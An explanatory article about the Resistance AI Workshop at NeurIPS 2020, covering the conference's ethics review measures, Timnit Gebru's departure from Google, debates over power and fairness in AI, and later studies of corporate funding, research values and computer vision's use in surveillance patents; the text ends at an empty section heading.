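# The Resistance AI Workshop at NeurIPS 2020

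## Ethics and safety in machine learning before December 2020

The Resistance AI Workshop took place online on 11 December 2020, during NeurIPS, one of the largest conferences on machine learning (the branch of AI in which programs learn from data). Its fourteen organizers wanted the field to ask who gains and who loses power when someone builds an AI system. In their conference abstract, *Resistance AI Workshop*, Kite, Tesfaldet and colleagues (2020) argued that AI research had been moving power towards governments and companies and away from marginalized communities, and that NeurIPS had no venue for dealing with the root of the problem. This criticism was pointed because NeurIPS had just begun to require every author to discuss the effects of their research on society.

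### The conference and its workshops

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) meets once a year. The thirty-fourth meeting was planned for Vancouver but ran online from 6 to 12 December 2020 because of the pandemic. The technology news site VentureBeat reported in its AI newsletter that week that 22,000 people attended, compared with 13,000 in person the year before.

The core of the event is the main conference, where researchers present peer-reviewed papers. Under NeurIPS's *Call For Papers* (2020), authors submitted anonymous papers with up to eight pages of content in June, and reviewers judged them on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Authors learned the outcome in late September. A main conference paper has about the same standing in machine learning as an article in a leading journal has in other fields.

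Workshops run separately from the main conference. A group of researchers proposes a theme, invites speakers and usually selects some short contributions from an open call. The standard for acceptance is lower and decisions are faster. For example, another workshop at NeurIPS (2020), on the broader impacts of AI research, took papers of at most four pages, replied within three weeks of the deadline, and accepted work that had already appeared elsewhere, provided it was not machine learning research. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2020) classed workshops without official proceedings as non-archival, so authors could present a paper at one and later submit it to the main conference. Workshops are therefore a good place to try out an argument, but acceptance at one is weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at the main conference.

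### Ethics, safety and the critical tradition

The main conference already covered the social side of machine learning. Its call for papers listed ten subject areas, and the tenth, "Social Aspects of ML", grouped AI safety with fairness, accountability and privacy, though researchers working on these topics had quite different concerns.

AI ethics is research and advocacy on the harms of AI systems in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial facial recognition software made mistakes on up to 35% of dark-skinned women and almost no white men. One of the field's main venues is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, or FAccT.

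AI safety is research on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control, especially with very capable AI systems. Alignment is the part that tries to make a system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. This is difficult because designers have to express a goal in some measurable form, and a capable system may satisfy the measure in a way that nobody wanted. For instance, a program that learns to maximize clicks on a news site may promote whatever makes readers angriest.

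The critical tradition, which includes Black feminist and decolonial thought, studies technology as part of unequal social relations. Its scholars doubt that anyone can judge a tool apart from the people who own it and the people they use it on. Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton professor who wrote *Race After Technology*, applied this view to both hopes and fears about AI, saying that people who expect technology to "save us or slay us" give up their own part in designing it. VentureBeat reported her remarks in a 2019 article on power in AI ethics.

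People moved between these groups. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist best known for work on AI safety, helped organize the workshop on broader impacts with Deborah Raji, who audits commercial systems for bias. Pratyusha Kalluri, one of the Resistance AI organizers, held a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, according to the Paul and Daisy Soros Fellowship for New Americans' *About Pratyusha Kalluri*.

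### The ethics measures of 2020

NeurIPS introduced two main measures that year. The first was the broader impact statement, a section in which authors had to discuss the possible good and bad consequences of their work for society. Reviewers could not reject a paper because of this section alone, and authors could simply write that it did not apply if their work was very theoretical. The second measure allowed the conference to reject a paper, regardless of its scientific quality, over methods, applications or data that "create or reinforce unfair bias" or whose main purpose was harm or injury. Authors also had to disclose their funding and competing interests.

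Under NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), each reviewer said whether the impact statement was adequate and, separately, whether the paper raised ethical concerns. Ethical concerns were not supposed to affect the reviewer's score. If the area chair (the researcher supervising the reviewers) shared the concern, specialists in ethics and machine learning would look at the paper.

Computational Complexity's *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a blog about theoretical computer science, quotes the organizers' figures. A pool of 22 ethics reviewers assessed thirteen papers. The conference rejected four on ethical grounds and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as rewriting the impact section or removing a problematic dataset. Only papers with strong technical reviews went to the pool, so the count leaves out any weaker papers that raised ethical concerns. The organizers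 considered the process a success, but the blogger was less sure, because an outsider who didn't know the criteria could not tell whether the four papers were rejected because their authors had broken professional norms or had merely asked questions that reviewers disliked. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one paper on ethical grounds.

People argued more about the impact statement than about the rejections. VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020) collected early reactions. Roger Grosse, of the Vector Institute in Toronto, expected the rule to trivialize important issues and suggested that the conference's corporate sponsors should also have to publish impact statements. Raji thought the rule was a step in the right direction, because companies turn research into products so quickly that researchers need to think early about how others will use their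 work. Joseph Redmon, who had created a widely used system for detecting objects in images, had already given up computer vision research over its dangers. He thought almost no facial recognition research would get published if researchers took its social impact seriously.

The rule also interested people on the safety side. Ofer's post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers* drew attention to the new wording on LessWrong, a forum where people had long debated AI safety. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021) analysed it in more depth in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*. Most of them worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, including those from advanced AI. They compared the statement with the review boards that approve research on human subjects. These boards review a project before it begins, but mostly consider direct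 effects on the participants. The NeurIPS statement also covered later uses of a result, but researchers wrote it after they had finished the work, when little could change.

Prunkl and colleagues thought the rule could help researchers notice risks that others were not in a position to see, and help regulators learn of them earlier. They also feared that authors would treat ethics as a formality at the end of a project, and that the rule gave the false impression that technical researchers are the best judges of their own work's impact. They had little evidence of outcomes, so the effects they listed are reasoned expectations, based largely on the experience of funding agencies and review boards.

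A workshop on 12 December, the day after the Resistance AI Workshop, addressed these disputes. In *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research*, Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues (2020) asked how concern about harm should change how researchers choose questions, carry out and evaluate their work, and publish it. Panels discussed ethical oversight in peer review, harms caused by AI research, and whether researchers should work on controversial applications such as predictive policing. Another panel used language technology as a case study in responsible publication.

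Nearly all of this concerns what researchers should foresee and disclose, and when they should hold something back. The Resistance AI organizers were asking whom research serves, which such measures can leave unchanged. A paper might include a frank impact statement, pass ethics review, and still be useful chiefly to a police force or a company that already has a great deal of power over the people it watches. The difference is one of emphasis, though. The call for the 12 December workshop also invited proposals for giving affected populations a say in research agendas, and Raji and Gebru appeared on the programmes of both events.

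### Gebru's departure from Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell and had co-founded Black in AI, an organization that supports Black researchers in the field. On 2 December, four days before NeurIPS opened, she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her. Google said she had resigned.

The quarrel began with *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper by Gebru, Mitchell, the linguist Emily Bender and others on the risks of large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing. The paper discussed environmental costs, bias, and datasets too large to document. Google was using such a model in its search engine. On 7 December, five days after Gebru's announcement, NeurIPS gave one of its best paper awards to the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's language model and the largest at the time.

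Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces the central document from each side. In an email to an internal list for women and their allies, Gebru wrote that more than thirty researchers had received the paper for comment and that Google's public relations and policy staff had known of it before she began writing. She said a senior manager then called a meeting with a few hours' notice and ordered her to retract it within days. Her own manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had written them. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, nobody at Google was accountable for results.

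Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different account. He said the authors had shared the paper for company review one day before the conference deadline, although the rules required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers then found that it ignored relevant work, including research on more efficient models and on reducing bias. According to Dean, Gebru responded with a list of conditions, including being told the name of everyone he had consulted, and said she would leave and work out an end date if Google did not meet them. Google accepted this as a resignation.

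Google employees disputed Dean's version in an open letter. They wrote that Gebru's manager Samy Bengio and a subject expert had approved the paper in September, that the authors never received written feedback, and that the final version was not due for more than a month. The two sides' dates can both be right, since Google's reviewers may have had only a day before submission while the authors still had weeks to make corrections. If so, Dean's complaint about late notice does not explain why Google wanted the paper withdrawn instead of revised.

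Google and Gebru agree that she set conditions but dispute whether she resigned. ACS's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* quotes her reply, "I hadn't resigned". By her account, she had said she would respond after her holiday. Even by Dean's account, she had offered to settle a leaving date, so it was Google that decided to end her employment at once. Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*, reported that Gebru said the company also told her that her email was inconsistent with a manager's duties.

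The reaction reached NeurIPS within days. Conferences depend on volunteers to review papers, and by one count Google contributed more papers to AI conferences than any other organization in the world. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020), some computer scientists, whose number is not given, declined to review Google's work until the company changed its position on Gebru. By 7 December, 1,600 Google employees and more than 2,600 outside supporters had signed a letter of protest. Hugo Larochelle, who was general chair of NeurIPS and led a Google research group in Montreal, praised Gebru's work but did not answer a question about what the affair implied for corporate influence on research.

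### Sponsors

That question also applied to sponsorship. Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was a platinum sponsor of NeurIPS. During the conference, the *Washington Post* reported that Huawei was thought to be working on a "Uighur alarm", software that would let the authorities track members of a mostly Muslim minority in China. When VentureBeat asked how NeurIPS considered ethics when accepting sponsors, a spokesperson replied on 11 December that the conference was forming a committee to set criteria for vetting them. NeurIPS had required every author to discuss ethics since the spring but was only starting to decide what to require of sponsors, which is roughly the gap Grosse had pointed to.

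Others went further in a statement that, according to Inside Higher Ed, urged conferences to decline sponsorship from organizations such as Google and to refuse papers that company lawyers had edited. In early 2021, after Google had dismissed Mitchell too, FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship, Times Higher Education reported in *Conference suspends Google sponsorship after ethics experts exit*.

### "AI for good" and radical AI

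The Resistance AI organizers also criticized "AI for good", a common label for projects that apply AI to causes such as health, education or the environment. In a statement to VentureBeat, they said they were frustrated with its limitations and with how it could be "co-opted as a form of ethics-washing". Ethics-washing means using talk of ethics to improve an organization's image without changing what it does. For example, a company might publicize a wildlife project while it continues to sell surveillance software. The organizers added that many of them were close to large technology companies and universities, and that they wanted to do better at involving people without such institutional power.

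Ben Green had raised this complaint at NeurIPS a year earlier in *"Good" isn't good enough*, a paper for the conference's workshop on AI for social good. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid, two computer scientists at Canadian universities, drew on Green and others in *Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration* (2020) to set out what they called radical AI. They argued that a "neutral" tool in an unequal society tends to preserve the inequality. Removing bias from the tool does not solve this, since a surveillance system that works equally well on everyone still puts them under surveillance. They therefore wanted the people affected by AI to help decide what developers build, and whether to build it at all. They also gave a reason why ethics-washing is easy that does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith. No regulator obliges developers to consult the people whom a system affects, and developers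 who ignore what those people say face no clear penalty.

To the Resistance AI organizers, radical AI meant addressing the root of AI's harms, which they took to be the distribution of power. They borrowed the word from the Black feminist scholar Angela Davis, for whom being radical means "grasping things at the root". A group called the Radical AI Network is also part of the workshop's background, but there is little public record of it. Neither the home page of the Resistance AI Workshop (2020) nor the conference's official listing mentions it, and it is unclear which of the fourteen organizers belonged to it. Some of the organizers had worked together before. Kalluri, in *Highlighted talks*, lists a 2020 FAccT session on "dreaming up radical futures" for AI, and three of its five presenters, Kalluri, Elliot Creager and Raphael Gontijo Lopes, later helped organize the December workshop.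 The Radical AI podcast was a separate venture, and its hosts, Dylan Doyle-Burke and Jessie J Smith, were not among the organizers.

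## The workshop of 11 December 2020 and its argument about power

The Resistance AI organizers put their case in one paragraph, which they published with small differences on the workshop's home page and in the NeurIPS programme. It has four steps:

1. AI research does not produce neutral tools.
2. It has concentrated power in governments and companies and moved it away from marginalized communities.
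3. The root of the problem is therefore how technology rearranges power.
4. Researchers should resist AI that centralizes power and build systems that spread it.

### Facts and values in the argument

In a paper the organizers accepted, Roewer-Despres and Berscheid argued that neutrality "implicitly endorses the status quo", so that a researcher who takes no position on an unequal society helps to maintain it. Comparing who benefits from a tool could show whether it is neutral in the sense of helping everyone equally, but their claim is partly a judgement about responsibility, which data cannot settle. Someone could agree that a translation program has unequal effects and still deny that its inventor is to blame for them.

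The claim that AI research has concentrated power is empirical. Supporting it would require comparing what governments, companies and marginalized communities could each do before and after the research, and estimating what would have happened without it. That estimate is hard to make because large companies were also gaining power for reasons unrelated to AI. The organizers gave no figures and wrote only that the trend had become "increasingly clear".

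Some evidence supported this argument. The sociologist Mike Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, pointed to OpenAI, which began as a non-profit and then took money from Microsoft to pay for computing power. Two days before the workshop, according to VentureBeat's *AI Weekly NeurIPS 2020 and the hope for change* (2020), someone asked Chris Bishop, the director of a Microsoft Research lab, whether big companies' hold on infrastructure and talent was stifling innovation. Bishop answered that cloud computing lets developers rent machines they could not afford to buy. Renting makes it cheaper to start a project, but the owner of the machines still sets the price and the terms.

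Calling power the root of AI's harms is a further causal claim. If it is right, the harms should persist when engineers fix other causes, such as poor data, and shrink when the people affected gain control. Testing this would require comparing similar systems under different owners or rules. The organizers' wording also varies slightly. They wrote that "technology rearranges power" on the workshop's home page, but wrote of "how technology is used to rearrange power" in its programme entry. The second wording more readily allows that the same technology could do good if other people used it.

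The recommendation to researchers assumes that power ought to be more widely spread, a value judgement that the organizers did not defend separately. Many people would agree in general but want exceptions. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid themselves wanted regulators for AI, which would give governments more power over developers. Zajko favoured radical approaches, but he thought parts of the existing order were worth keeping and that radical change could be "beneficial, dangerous, or necessary".

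### Why fairness seemed too weak

In 2020, the usual technical response to harm from AI was to look for bias and remove it. Zajko pointed out that researchers used "bias" in two senses. A system may be inaccurate, as when face recognition fails more often on dark-skinned women, or it may accurately reproduce a pattern that people object to, as when an image search for a male-dominated job returns mostly photos of men. Better data can correct the errors, but someone still has to decide what the image search should show.

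Researchers had argued about this a few months earlier, after a program for sharpening photos turned Barack Obama's face into a white man's. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in AI, said that such systems are biased when their data is biased. Many critics, including Black scholars of AI, objected that he was ignoring years of work on other causes of bias.

Even a system without errors can preserve inequality. A hiring program might give equally qualified applicants equal scores, but that doesn't address why some of them had better schools. Zajko made a similar point about policing. Developers often treat a lower crime rate as a stand-in for justice and security, so they build more accurate tools for the police. Those tools do little to help people whom the police make unsafe.

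He concluded that in a world without bias, everyone could be "equally surveilled and controlled", or equally exposed to predatory lenders. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid quoted the remark about surveillance in their workshop paper. Suppose a city's police cameras misidentify Black women more often than white men, and engineers then remove the difference. The system is now fairer by a common measure, but by the organizers' standard it may be worse, because the police can track everyone reliably.

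This shows that fairness is not enough, but fairness still matters. Someone the police might arrest over a false match has good reason to want fewer errors, even in a system she would rather abolish. Some ideas of equality also come close to what the organizers wanted. Substantive equality, as Zajko described it, requires moving resources to disadvantaged groups, which leaves the people who benefit from the present arrangement somewhat worse off.

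### Involving the people a system targets

Roewer-Despres and Berscheid tried to turn the criticism into a way of working. They thought radical AI had not spread because it lacked infrastructure, meaning institutions and public services as well as physical things. They compared AI with medicines. A drug company has to show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, but most AI developers faced no such requirement. A company's internal ethics board was a poor substitute, since the company could press it to put business first.

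They proposed a principle called Continuous Subject-in-the-Loop Integration. The name comes from continuous integration, a practice in which programmers combine their work often to catch mistakes early. "Subjects" are the people a system targets. The two authors chose the word because developers often release systems without proper checks, which makes these people experimental subjects too. Subjects would take part in the first discussion of what a system should do, in its development, and in every update until its owner retires it. For a program that flags welfare claims for investigation, claimants would help decide what counts as suspicious before anyone wrote the code. Under most existing arrangements, they could at best appeal after losing their benefits.

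The paper has three tests for judging a proposal. Coverage is about whether something ensures that developers consult every affected group, not just the convenient ones. Integration is about how early and how closely subjects take part, whether developers act on their concerns, and whether the subjects want the project at all. Outlook is about whether subjects can propose their own systems as well as object to other people's.

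The authors then applied the tests to a framework they had published in 2019. Under that framework, developers would file a document on a system's technical limits and testing. Once a qualified third party had approved it, the client, such as a hospital, would file another on how it would use the system and handle appeals. The framework did badly:

- On coverage, developers and clients could still choose which communities to hear.
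- On integration, subjects entered only after the system was running, and could not ask whether anyone should use AI for the task.
- On outlook, the framework restrained bad systems but did nothing to encourage good ones.

The exercise is candid and shows that the tests can find fault with a well-meant proposal. But it is a weak trial of the principle itself, because the authors judged their own earlier plan and no developer had tried either the principle or the plan. They also did not say who decides when subjects and developers disagree, or when subjects disagree among themselves. Unless subjects can block a decision, a developer could listen to them without giving up much power.

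Participation is also work, and the paper noted that communities had no shared records of earlier consultations and no network for helping one another, so each had to start from scratch. It called for public education about AI and support for advocacy groups to reduce this burden. These proposals are fairly moderate for a workshop about resistance. The paper acknowledged this, arguing that filling such gaps would meet less friction than more radical changes and would help prepare for them.

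### The programme

The organizers were Kalluri, Creager and Gontijo Lopes, who had already worked together at FAccT, and Suzanne Kite, Mattie Tesfaldet, J Khadijah Abdurahman, William Agnew, Sayash Kapoor, Agata Foryciarz, Rose Wang, Marie-Therese Png, Manuel Sabin, Maria Skoularidou and Ramon Vilarino. They planned a day from 7:00 a.m. to 5:30 p.m. Pacific time. The published schedule allotted 180 minutes to two panels and a roundtable on Indigenous protocols, about 155 to group activities, and only 60 to invited talks. Another hour went to posters, which visitors viewed by moving avatars through an online space.

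The group activities began with half an hour of brainstorming about hopes and concerns, then 45 minutes of "dreaming up" Resistance AI, which NeurIPS's *Dreaming Up Resistance AI Activity* (2020) lists under Kalluri's name. A small-group discussion followed the roundtable, and late in the day the organizers set aside 55 minutes for "Making Tactics and Commitments". That session fits their stated aim of working out tactics with participants, though the timetable can't show how many people took part or what they decided.

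Both panels were titled "Tensions & Cultivating Resistance AI". The speakers on the first were the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the technology researcher Noopur Raval and Timnit Gebru, who had announced nine days earlier that Google had fired her. The second included more people who organize outside AI research. Hamid Khan and Mariella Saba campaigned against police surveillance in Los Angeles, and Biju Mathew worked with New York's taxi drivers. The other speakers were Seeta Peña Gangadharan, who studies how data systems affect marginalized people, and Vidushi Marda, of the free-expression group Article 19. The programme also lists one workshop organizer on each panel, Vilarino on the first and Foryciarz on the second, possibly as moderators.

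The four invited speakers, who had fifteen minutes each, were Salomon Kabongo, a machine learning researcher; Jamelle Watson-Daniels, research director of Data for Black Lives; Deborah Raji, by then a fellow at Mozilla; and Saadia Gabriel, a doctoral student in computer science.

The list of speakers changed before the event. The home page listed nine people, with more to be announced. Eight of them are in the NeurIPS programme, but Rediet Abebe, a computer scientist who had co-founded Black in AI with Gebru, is not. She may still have taken part, because the programme is incomplete. It also omits Micah Carroll, who is listed on NeurIPS's separate page for the second panel, *Tensions & Cultivating Resistance AI* (2020).

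The organizers had committed to inviting "nearly or all Black womxn or Indigenous speakers" ("womxn" is a spelling that some activists use to signal that they include trans women). They explained that these were leaders in the field whom the conversation had historically left out. The commitment applied their argument to something they controlled, which was who got to speak at a major conference. But it did less to reach people without institutional power, since six of the nine speakers they announced were academics or doctoral students.

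Cost was another barrier, since anyone who wanted to attend had to register for NeurIPS. The organizers planned to waive the workshop fee for as many people as possible who would not otherwise come. Applications closed on 6 December, a day before registration for the whole conference. It is unclear how many people received a waiver.

### The Indigenous protocols roundtable

Kite, a Lakota artist, organized the roundtable, according to Indigenous AI, the website of the working group behind it. The speakers were Ashley Cordes, a media scholar and member of the Coquille Nation; ʻŌiwi Parker Jones, a Native Hawaiian researcher at Oxford; and Jason Edward Lewis, a professor of computation arts at Concordia University in Montreal. Lewis had given the closing talk at another NeurIPS workshop, Indigenous in AI, the day before.

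The programme recommended, as background reading, the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group's *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which came out of two workshops in Hawaiʻi and 20 months of discussion. "Protocol" here means guidelines for starting, maintaining and changing relationships, including those with animals, rocks or wind. The contributors liked the overlap with computing, where a protocol is a set of rules that lets machines communicate. They thought engineers already build assumptions about proper behaviour into such rules, usually without noticing. The contributors also said there is no single Indigenous perspective and that none of them spoke for their communities.

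Their seven guidelines make shifting power more concrete. For instance, developers should work with a particular community and answer to that community first. They should consider the ethics of a system from the mining of its materials to their disposal. Under the guideline on data sovereignty, Indigenous communities control how others collect, analyse and use their data. An outsider can check this by finding out who had the right to refuse.

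During the working group's second workshop, an all-Indigenous team spent five days building Hua Kiʻi, a prototype app that recognizes objects and gives the Hawaiian words for them. Although the team controlled the project, it had to use existing software modules, which other people had designed around non-Indigenous languages, and digital dictionaries with flaws dating from colonial times.

The workshop organizers' statement was concerned with power between people, while contributors to the working group's position paper also asked whether AI systems themselves might belong in a community's circle of relationships. Lewis explained this to Davidson (2020), who was writing for CIFAR, the Canadian research organization that supported the project. Lewis objected to thinking of AI as a slave with a human master, and said people should treat these systems with respect and teach them to respect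 people in return.

### Can anyone measure a shift in power?

The organizers did not say how to tell whether a system had shifted power, or by how much. Power can mean money, legal authority, control over data, or the ability to avoid being watched. One system may increase some of these and reduce others, and different people may gain and lose.

Machine translation is a good example. Amandalynne Paullada, a doctoral student in linguistics, examined it in a workshop paper and again in *Machine Translation Shifts Power*, a 2021 essay in The Gradient. US immigration officers had instructions to use Google Translate on the social media posts of people seeking to enter the country, which gave officers more power over travellers. Google's data and computing resources had put it far ahead of university groups, giving the company more power over the field. Free translation also let people read public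 health advice during the pandemic. Masakhane, a project by and for Africans, let speakers of African languages help create tools for those languages, even without training in computing.

Paullada's account also shows that adding a language may not help its speakers in the way they want. In 2005, leaders of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people in Chile, sued Microsoft over a version of Windows in their language. Microsoft had worked with the Chilean government without asking the Mapuche. The lawsuit failed. Mapuche speakers might have found the software useful, but their leaders thought the decision to make it was theirs.

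The same mixture appears in *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025), which covers both the risk of concentrating technology and power in a few multinational companies and the use of translation to save lives in crises.

Narrower questions are easier to answer, such as whether a traveller can see the translation that an officer relied on, correct a mistake in it, or refuse the search. Each has a definite answer, which could change after a new rule or new software. Combining the answers is harder. There is no obvious way to weigh one person's access to medical advice against another's exposure to a border search, so any total would depend on value judgements.

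Fairness has a similar problem, as defenders of the power framing could point out, because researchers use several definitions of it that contradict one another. But two people who agree on a technical definition of fairness can usually calculate the same result from the same data, while with power they may still disagree about what to count. The power framing is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask before building a system than for ranking two systems or deciding whether a conference should reject a paper.

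Moving power to a marginalized group may also fail to spread it. The position paper includes a short story by Michael Running Wolf, set in a future Hawaiʻi that has regained its sovereignty. Visitors must use an AI guide, the state penalizes most public use of languages other than Hawaiian, and social credit scores encourage respectful behaviour. A people who had lost their country now use AI to watch and control individuals. The workshop statement joins two aims, giving power to those who lack it and preventing anyone from having too much. The story, though fictional, illustrates how the first could be achieved without the second.

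The organizers had admitted to VentureBeat that they had ties to large companies and universities. These ties do not make the workshop's argument wrong, and may have helped the group get a place at NeurIPS. But Roewer-Despres and Berscheid had warned that people with advantages tend to imagine futures in which they keep them, and their warning could apply to critics of AI as well as to its developers.

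At least one of the workshop's organizers later co-wrote *Technologies of Resistance to AI* (Agnew, McKee and colleagues, 2023), which defined such technologies as tools and practices that "shift power to those impacted by oppressive power relations". All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind.

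## The accepted works and what followed from them

The Resistance AI organizers accepted 35 works and listed them without sorting them by type. Going by the titles, about twenty were essays or theory, about ten were art, and three look like empirical studies. The only obvious working tool was LowKey, a program that alters photographs to defeat face recognition.

The art included a comic, a poem, a sound piece and a children's colouring book. Among the essays, Lelia Hampton wrote as a Black feminist about algorithmic oppression, and Charles Earl wrote about what historically Black colleges could bring to an "abolitionist's AI". The hosts of the Radical AI podcast proposed a definition of radical AI. Roewer-Despres and Berscheid described their plan for involving the people a system targets. Benjamin Laufer criticized software that scores people's risk of reoffending, and Alan Chan discussed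 what a graduate student can do about the ethical impact of AI research.

Some of this work was under way before the workshop. Kalluri had given a talk called "The Values of Machine Learning" in 2019, a year before she and her co-authors presented a study with almost the same name. The essay "Against Scale" was public by October 2020. The workshop gave such projects an audience, but it was not solely responsible for what became of them.

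### Company money in AI ethics

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. The title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry effort to recruit sympathetic scientists. In the paper, which appeared at a conference on AI, ethics and society, Abdalla and Abdalla thank the workshop's reviewers for their feedback.

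In 1954, after press reports linked smoking to cancer, tobacco companies took out a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate with the people who protect public health. They also created a research council, which had spent over $130 million by 1986. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with tobacco's effects on health. The lawyers who controlled the money turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. At a trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

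From this history, Abdalla and Abdalla took four purposes that funding can serve, and looked for each among technology companies:

- making the company look socially responsible
- influencing universities' events and decisions
- influencing what individual scientists study
- finding receptive academics who can help the company against regulators and in court

They examined influence over events by looking up the organizers of NeurIPS workshops on ethics or fairness from 2015 to 2019. All but one workshop had at least one organizer with a current or recent job at a big technology company. The exception was a workshop on AI in financial services, whose organizers included the heads of AI at four big banks. The standard is demanding, since one former employee in a large group is enough to fail it. The Resistance AI Workshop might also have failed, given its organizers' ties to such companies.

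To study influence over individuals, the two authors checked the websites and CVs of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could classify the funding of 33 professors who had published on AI ethics. Of these, 19 (58%) had at some point received grants or awards from a big technology company. Counting graduate funding and past jobs, including internships, 32 of the 33 had a financial tie to such a company.

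Another 16 professors who worked on AI ethics gave too little information to classify. If none of them had received direct funding, the 58% would fall to 39%, and if all of them had, it would rise to 71%. According to the paper's tables, companies had also directly funded 58% of AI professors in general (48 of the 83 whose funding was clear). These figures are therefore no evidence that companies singled out ethics researchers, though the conflict of interest exists either way.

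Abdalla and Abdalla wrote that they could not prove that companies were trying to influence academia. The tobacco industry's intentions became public only because courts forced it to release internal documents. But the pair argued that influence doesn't require intent, because researchers who need grants will drift towards questions that funders like. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't test whether funded researchers reach different conclusions from unfunded ones. Its most direct evidence of interference comes from leaked documents in which Google told scientists it employed, not academics it funded, to "strike a positive tone".

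"The Grey Hoodie Project" openly says that it uses tobacco as a comparison partly because of the "negative gut reaction" it provokes. Academics who read early drafts had insisted that peer review would protect them. The comparison made readers engage more critically, but it could also make them assume guilt. The paper acknowledges that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, which nobody would say of cigarette makers. It recommends that all researchers publish their funding online and that anyone who studies the social effects of a company's technology be financially independent.

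### What researchers value and who uses their work

Two of the workshop's organizers, Kalluri and Agnew, and one of its speakers, Abeba Birhane, wrote "Values of Machine Learning" with three others. The expanded version, *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021), passed peer review at FAccT in 2022. It examined the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML, another leading machine learning conference, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019.

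The team read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented a property of research as desirable. They started with a short list of ethical principles and user rights, so they would notice if these were missing, and added other values as they found them. They also judged how well each paper connected its work to a social need and whether it discussed possible harm.

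Birhane's doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), contains an earlier count of the same 100 papers. Comparing the two counts shows how much the numbers depend on how the papers were coded.

| Share of papers that | Birhane, thesis | Birhane and colleagues, published version |
|---|---|---|
| valued performance | 87% | 96% |
| valued generalization (working on new data or tasks) | 79% | 89% |
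| valued efficiency | 73% | 84% |
| valued novelty | 63% | 77% |
| mentioned a need in society | 28% | 32% |
| rigorously justified the link to that need | 3% | 4% |
| mentioned possible harm | 2% | 2% |
| mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons | 0% | 0% |

The common values rose by about ten points, but the overall pattern stayed the same. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of annotators scored 0.45 on which values a paper contained and 0.79 on whether it discussed harm. The finding about harm is therefore more reliable than the exact percentage for any one value.

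Conference papers are an imperfect guide to what their authors care about. They are short, and researchers write them to persuade reviewers. All 100 papers came out before NeurIPS began requiring impact statements in 2020, which partly explains the lack of discussion of harm. Choosing papers by citations left out less popular research, which may have had other priorities. The team chose highly cited papers deliberately, because such papers influence other researchers, and made no claim about machine learning papers in general.

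Their boldest conclusion is that the field defines its main values in ways that centralize power. For example, researchers usually measure performance as an average over all cases, so a system can score well while failing a small group of people. Researchers also value very large datasets, which only rich organizations can easily collect. These arguments are reasonable, but the counts don't prove them. Efficiency could spread power, since a method that needs fewer resources lets a small laboratory do what only a large company could do before. The figures on company ties are more direct evidence. The share of papers with authors or funding from companies rose from 45% in 2008 and 2009 to 79% a decade later.

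Other researchers have built on the method. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) adapted its definition of a value and chose ten that a computer could look for. *Research Borderlands* (2025) then used those ten, with a list of words that indicate them, to compare how different research communities write. Birhane and colleagues had warned that keyword searches and simple classifiers miss values that authors express subtly, so these studies can cover many more papers but probably identify the values in each one less accurately.

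The closest successor is *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (2023), by Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, including Birhane. It cites the values study and examines how inventors use published research in computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. The team linked more than 19,000 papers from the field's main conference, published between 1990 and 2020, to more than 23,000 patents that cite them. A later version appeared in *Nature* in 2025.

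They started by reading 100 papers and 100 patents closely. About 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents dealt with data about people, and most of these concerned bodies or body parts such as faces. The wording often obscured this. One paper states that it uses "objects" to cover human body parts as well. Another never mentions people in its text, but the tiny labels in its first figure include "person sitting".

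From this reading, the team drew up a list of words that indicate surveillance and searched all the patents for them. Of the 1990s papers cited by any patent, half had been used in a surveillance patent. For the 2010s it was 79%, and the number of such papers had grown more than fivefold. At 74% of institutions and in 83% of countries, most cited papers were used in surveillance patents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a few bad actors are responsible.

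However, the study defines surveillance very broadly, as gathering or attending to data that someone could connect to other people. A patent counted if it contained a single indicator word, and the words cover everyday places as well as bodies. A car that brakes for pedestrians could therefore be counted alongside a system for tracking protesters. The team checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words, but this doesn't separate harmless uses from oppressive ones. Many patents also never become products. The study is strong evidence that computer vision is largely about observing people, but weaker evidence of how much surveillance has resulted from it.

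### Tools that need nobody's permission

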